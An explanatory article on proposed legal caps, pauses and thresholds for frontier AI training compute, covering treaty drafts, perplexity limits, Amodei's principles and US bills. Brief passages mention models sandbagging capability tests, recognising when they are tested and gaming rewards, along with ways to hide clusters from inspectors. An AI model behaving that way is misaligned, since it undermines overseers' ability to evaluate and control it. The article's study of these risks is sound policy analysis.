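# Legal caps on frontier AI training compute and the politics of training pauses

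## Training compute and the ways a law can limit it

An AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters step by step as it processes text and other data. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the total for one model is its training compute. A law could limit training compute through a cap, which would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount, or through a pause, which would stop some or all training of the most capable models for a time. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has enacted either. Officials in both places have instead used training compute in milder rules, to decide which models a company has to report, test and secure.

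Any limit would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train models in stages, and the effect of a limit depends on which stages the law counts. Pretraining, which has historically used by far the most compute, trains the model on general data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), then shapes its behaviour and skills.

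### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. It is easy to mix up with FLOP/s, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example: an Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. (The notation 10^20 means a one followed by twenty zeros, so each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase.)

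There are two common ways to estimate the total for a whole model, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The quicker one needs only two facts:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters (those used to process any given piece of data), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The model uses roughly one multiplication and one addition to read the token, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

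DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, makes a good worked case because its makers published the numbers. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much.

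The other method starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, by their peak speed, and by utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve in practice. This gives a check on the DeepSeek figure. The company's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a little under two months. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by that time gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is some 35% of the 989 trillion that the European Commission takes as the peak of the H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H800 for sale in China. It is a believable figure. (Utilisation in the strict sense was lower, since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format that the chip handles faster. The Commission's method counts every operation alike, whatever its precision.)

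A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure that recurs in American texts, would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, assuming a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 40% utilisation and no interruptions. Together the chips would deliver about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, completing the run in some 2.5 million seconds. The run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, it would take nearly four years at 40% utilisation.

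The same assumptions help show the scale of other amounts of compute. The GPT-4 figure below is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. By mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as having the largest known training run, and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

| Training run or legal line | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40% |
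|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 23 hours |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 3 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| Threshold in US texts | 10^26 | 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 months |

Outsiders often cannot calculate a model's training compute because companies don't disclose their parameter and chip counts. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a regulator who wants a more accurate figure has to get it from the developer.

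People also disagree about what belongs in the total. The European Commission counts nearly all compute that adds to the finished model's abilities, including post-training. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. When a new model learns from an older one, a technique called distillation, the compute that went into the older model does not count either.

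Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the measured link between compute and performance concerns pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, with 14% the highest share they found for a large model. Those figures predate the large amounts of compute later used for reinforcement learning. But they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Leaving out post-training does little harm when the threshold only triggers a duty to report, but under a cap it would create a loophole, since a developer could stop pretraining just below the limit and use the rest of its compute for post-training. Similarly, the Commission's 30% margin of error for compute estimates is tolerable when crossing the threshold means filing paperwork, but much less so when crossing it is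 illegal.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about what a model can do and how much harm might follow, and compute is a stand-in for both. Its great advantage is that it can be known before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn of a model's abilities only after training, or even after release, which is too late if the model is dangerous or a thief can copy it. A frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so a developer plans it in detail and can work out its compute, 6ND, before training starts.

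Few organisations use much compute, either. The 10^26 run described above takes about 70 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the chips alone cost $140 million; Heim and Koessler, using more optimistic assumptions, estimate $70 million. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run ten times larger would need at least 200,000 chips. The final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the total for a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. The hardware is also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States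 and about 10% to China. Belfield concludes that governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies and leave universities and start-ups alone.

Compute use is also fairly hard to fake. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer ran, and for how long, without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and Koessler note that, with a given set of methods, a developer cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, but it might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker.

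Training compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to bring more ability, though sometimes in jumps. More ability tends to bring more risk, but how much depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour using compute, still call it "a very crude proxy" for risk. Algorithmic progress weakens the relationship further, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a pause built on a compute limit, but they concede that such progress would soon put any fixed number out of date, so they propose that an expert panel revise it regularly.

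A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. This weakens the claim that compute rules affect only a handful of companies, unless the threshold rises with the frontier. But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold.

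### Threshold, licence, cap and pause

Four different instruments can hang on the same number of FLOP, and they demand very different things of a developer.

A compute threshold, or reporting threshold, is an amount of training compute above which certain duties apply but training remains legal. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and required companies to tell the government about training runs above it and share the results of safety tests. Neither threshold is a cap, so xAI was free to train Grok-3, which exceeded both at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European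 market, but this power does not extend to training.

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should work only as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards their developers need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also from 2024, similarly treats limits on compute, capability and risk as separate tools that cannot replace one another.

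Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it starts a training run. Belfield sketches how such a system could develop from a reporting duty. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually the regulator would approve or refuse each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Governments could enforce this by letting only compliant companies build up large stocks of advanced chips.

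A compute cap bans training above a set amount of compute, however careful the developer, and developers cannot apply for permission to exceed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that combines a cap with a licence. The treaty would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3's training run would be over the cap, and the cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach it in seven hours.

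Scher and colleagues would ban training above one hundredth of the American reporting threshold, which is surprisingly low for a ban. Heim and Koessler reason that stricter requirements should, other things equal, have higher thresholds, so that heavy burdens fall on few models. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that setting the threshold too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Whether this argument is persuasive depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

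A pause is temporary. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe theirs as a halt to training above a compute threshold, which amounts to a temporary cap. But a pause does not need a threshold. A law could suspend all frontier training regardless of size, and a company can stop its own training without any law. Pacing is weaker than a pause, since developers deliberately slow frontier work without stopping it. A long pause is harder to distinguish from a cap. Scher and colleagues want their prohibition to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, which they think may take decades.

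### "Super Intelligence" and the main dates

Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond human abilities, and people who call for a ban on it use the word in that sense. The US administration now uses it for AI in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains that the new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a program that recommends films would qualify. Giella still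 found both terms on the same government web pages, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023. Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

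In late 2025, a public statement cited by Scher and colleagues called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties on the largest models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over those models began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The "Super Intelligence" order came in September, and in early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

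## Proposed ceilings on training compute and their alternatives

Four published proposals set a numerical cap on training compute, and the caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare them in *How to Catch a GPU*. The proposals are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the pause plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. The last two would also limit the speed of a computing cluster, in FLOP/s, which determines how quickly its owner could reach the cap.

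| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster speed forbidden above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Time to reach the cap on 100,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training of older models) | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none | 3 days |
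| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10 months |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10 months |

The 10^25 figure is the least firm. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring "higher scrutiny", but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten list it as a prohibition.

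The speed limits can matter more than the caps. A cluster at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would have the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, one such cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year and need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit could reach the cap in just under ten months.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any training run known by mid-2026, since the largest, Grok 4, used about half that. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The lowest cap would have been restrictive from the start, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already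 passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

### How the strictest draft would work

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, think superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly lead to human extinction. Their draft adopts mechanisms from arms control. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under a director-general would approve training runs and organise inspections day to day.

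The ban at 10^24 FLOP covers every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers of new models can't avoid it by shifting compute to post-training. Existing models are harder to control because developers have already published the parameters of many of the models above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues would instead limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

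A developer that wanted to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to report the run and show the technical body its code, training data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from the United States and from China would then each have to approve the run in writing, on site. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a halt if its abilities looked worrying. The body could also make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even above 10^24 FLOP.

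All of this depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models for customers. Inspectors would use cameras and measure power and network traffic to confirm that nobody was training anything large. If they could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

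The figure of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, while a lower limit would be hard to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. The limit also has to make illegal training too slow to be practical. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed to about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that they achieve half of it:

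time = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

The same chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, they would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Finding hidden clusters is the weakest part of any plan to cap training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. With 10,000, it would take three days, but reaching 10^27 would take eight years. A low cap is therefore much harder to police, though it leaves a wider safety margin if everyone obeys it.

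Sales records and company documents reveal more than satellites do. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that fuller tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also advise governments to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips. They warn that most technical methods for checking what chips are doing still need years of development, so verification would often depend on inspectors with physical access.

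Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building the limit into the chips. Each chip would count its own operations and stop at a set number unless an authority renewed its licence. Manufacturers could add a version to existing chips through a software update, perhaps within a year, but a well-resourced state might break it. A tamper-proof version would take several years of research.

### How better methods erode a cap

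Suppose that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer under a fixed cap C could train a model that would have required this much compute on the day the cap began:

C × g^t

Scher and colleagues take g to be 3. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives:

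| Years after the cap begins | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^32 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer under the strictest cap could match a training run of Grok 4's size after 5.7 years. It would take 2.7 years at tenfold annual progress and 1.5 years at sixtyfold. The choice between the published caps matters less than it seems, because algorithmic progress would make up the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in 6.3 years at the threefold rate and in only three years at the tenfold rate.

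The formula assumes a steady g, which is doubtful. The later figures for sixtyfold progress are absurd as forecasts, and a cap would probably slow progress somewhat, since developers could no longer test ideas in very large runs. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate.

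Progress also means that inspectors need to worry about smaller clusters. If the largest safe cluster is 16 H100s when the cap begins, threefold annual progress would reduce it to fewer than two H100s after two years and less than one after three. If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

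One answer is to keep lowering the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that their expert panel use a broad set of capability tests and lower the cap when a model reaches a given level with less compute than before. Under the draft treaty, the director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but would need the Executive Council's approval to keep the change beyond 30 days. To offset threefold annual progress, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. A ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would then take a little over four years to reach 10^22, the level below which Scher and colleagues leave training unrestricted. With tenfold annual progress, it would take two years.

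The other answer is to restrict research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here, because AI will keep improving through better algorithms if the law limits only compute. Barnett likewise thinks some research restrictions would be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months.

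Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. AI already speeds up this research. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Some gains do not depend on a large training run. Post-training can improve an existing model, and inference scaling lets a finished model work longer on each problem without using any training compute. Distributed training spreads one run across many sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention. Regulators could respond by monitoring how people run models or by tightening the limits on unmonitored clusters, but either step would make the system more intrusive.

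### When a cap ends

During a cap, developers may accumulate chips and methods that they cannot yet use for frontier training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls such idle compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

Suppose a cap lasts three years, during which training methods become three times as efficient each year and chip production grows enough to support a fivefold annual increase in the compute used for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have grown at that rate since 2020. On the day the cap ends, a developer could start a run with 125 times as much compute as the last one before the cap, using methods 27 times as efficient. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 3,400. Without the cap, developers would have made the same gains over three years and could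 have tested the models in between.

Restricting research would reduce the figure of 27, and limiting chip production would reduce the figure of 125. Scher and colleagues include both measures in their proposal. A cap on training alone includes neither measure, so its value depends heavily on how people use the time, for example to improve safety methods or security.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

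Governments that do not want to restrain AI today might want to later. The paper by Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, lists 15 developments that could make it too late. Barnett thinks governments could reverse four of them, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new paradigms (including inference scaling), the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that act autonomously.

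Once someone had developed a dangerous model, a ban on training would no longer be enough, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Training may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the result. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people used even small clusters. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so people can easily copy them, and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, so this point could come well before any model could directly cause a catastrophe.

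Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Barnett wants governments to prepare early, while the chips are still concentrated in relatively few large data centres. Preparation is easier to argue for than a cap, because people who think a ban is premature may still want the ability to impose one. It is still controversial, because monitoring chips gives governments more power over private companies. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their proposed system could be abused by governments, but they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

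### Rationing compute and using older models

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways for the United States to slow frontier development without setting a limit in FLOP. Its researchers are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile from about the milestone they call Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be useful, but all support trying moderate measures now.

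The simplest option is a pause. Companies would have to use all of their compute to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap because companies could produce training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

A longer-lasting version would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check these shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, because otherwise the compute used for customers could contribute to the companies' own research.

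The safety share relies on publication because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. A company that spent the 25% on improving its models would have to disclose the results to every competitor, which removes much of the incentive to do so. However, a company might avoid testing its newest methods if it had to reveal them, making the safety work less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share once the system works.

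The third option restricts the use of AI in AI research. For this research, companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. They would usually release a model to the public before using it for their own research, giving society more time to react. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as research, but they would not need to measure how capable a model was.

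The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress, using two team members' median assumptions. For the 70% and 25% shares, it assumed that the rule began at Automated Coder and that spillovers from safety research were worth another 5% of compute for capability work, giving developers the equivalent of 10% in all. Most of the time gained came at relatively low capability levels. The researchers consider this a drawback because they expect the greatest danger later, when more capable AI could also do more to help with safety.

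The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares did at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Its effect is largest if AI greatly accelerates research, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. People who doubt this acceleration will happen may find the rule easier to accept, since they would expect it to have little effect. The project also found that starting to pace before Automated Coder would mostly delay that milestone and do less to lengthen the period after it. Nobody has yet observed the process these results describe, so they are better for comparing the options than for predicting dates.

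American companies could also lose their lead if a rule binds only them. Scher and colleagues think Chinese developers would catch up about six months after an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates a year, because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods.

### Limits on risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government regulate risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

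That is an extraordinarily high limit. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project derives its limit from a similar total. In its example, assessors expect a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40% if the United States regulates them while staying ahead of China. For comparison, the project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The example's starting figures may make readers wonder why a government would allow AI development at all, though anyone who thinks the risk is far lower will not accept them.

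Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit rewards any measure that makes development safer. A company could earn permission to continue by using a less efficient but safer method, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. But a risk limit relies on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates of risk, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. An auditor who checks a share of compute has much less discretion.

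### Amodei's legislative principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. In it, he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

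The principles described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* would apply only to frontier developers. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.

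The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's rule, and older models could continue to help with research in the meantime. The shorter wait may make little difference if a new generation takes a year to develop, but it could become the main constraint on development if AI cuts that time to a month or two. It is therefore better suited to preventing a sudden acceleration than to slowing the present pace.

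The fifth principle would tie the pace of development to safety. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes these as checkpoints where a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

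Capability thresholds keep their meaning as algorithms improve, a clear advantage over a compute cap. But regulators usually cannot check them before training, so Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute even though they would prefer to limit capabilities. A developer might also make a model do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing how much it improves.

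Critics have called the principles too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments and outside testing but doubts that they would restrain a company that treated them as a formality. The essay does not settle who would decide whether a risk report was good enough, and much of the proposal's strength would depend on that.

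### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies limit their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that each company could adopt a series of common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

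A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its average loss L and its perplexity are:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better for both perplexity and loss, and since they rise and fall together, companies can use either to set a limit. OpenAI's published figures are losses, which Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. It also notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit.

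A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better pretraining methods. If a new method produces a stronger model with the same compute, the model's perplexity falls. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But thezvi points out that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different training data and different ways of splitting text into tokens.

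Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees serious problems with using it as a limit, mainly that it does not measure reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports the scores Kaplan used to show this. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
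|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

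Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit on pretraining could lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's own tests, models with more pretraining have tended to show less misaligned behaviour. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

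Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and a year's worth would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. The limit would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into post-training, which might speed up the remaining progress.

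Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, which according to IT之家 include capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan also supports two of Amodei's principles: placing outside auditors inside companies and requiring a delay before a company uses a frontier model to develop its successor.

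## Bills and laws: what legislatures have considered and passed

Members of Congress have introduced bills based on several of these ideas, and one includes a temporary compute cap. None has become law.

| Bill | Introduced | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Legal, with testing duties above 10^26 FLOP |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | 25 March 2026 | Legal, but nobody could build or upgrade AI data centres |
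| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Legal unless the commerce secretary suspends it over an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Legal, but developers must be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | 23 and 24 September 2026 | Illegal from 10^25 operations until a new department has safety rules; superintelligence banned permanently |

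### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain dangerous traits, and pause the training of large models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate them.

The ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says the ban covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors narrowed this definition during September. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that matched humans across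 "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the best models of 2026 were already illegal superintelligence.

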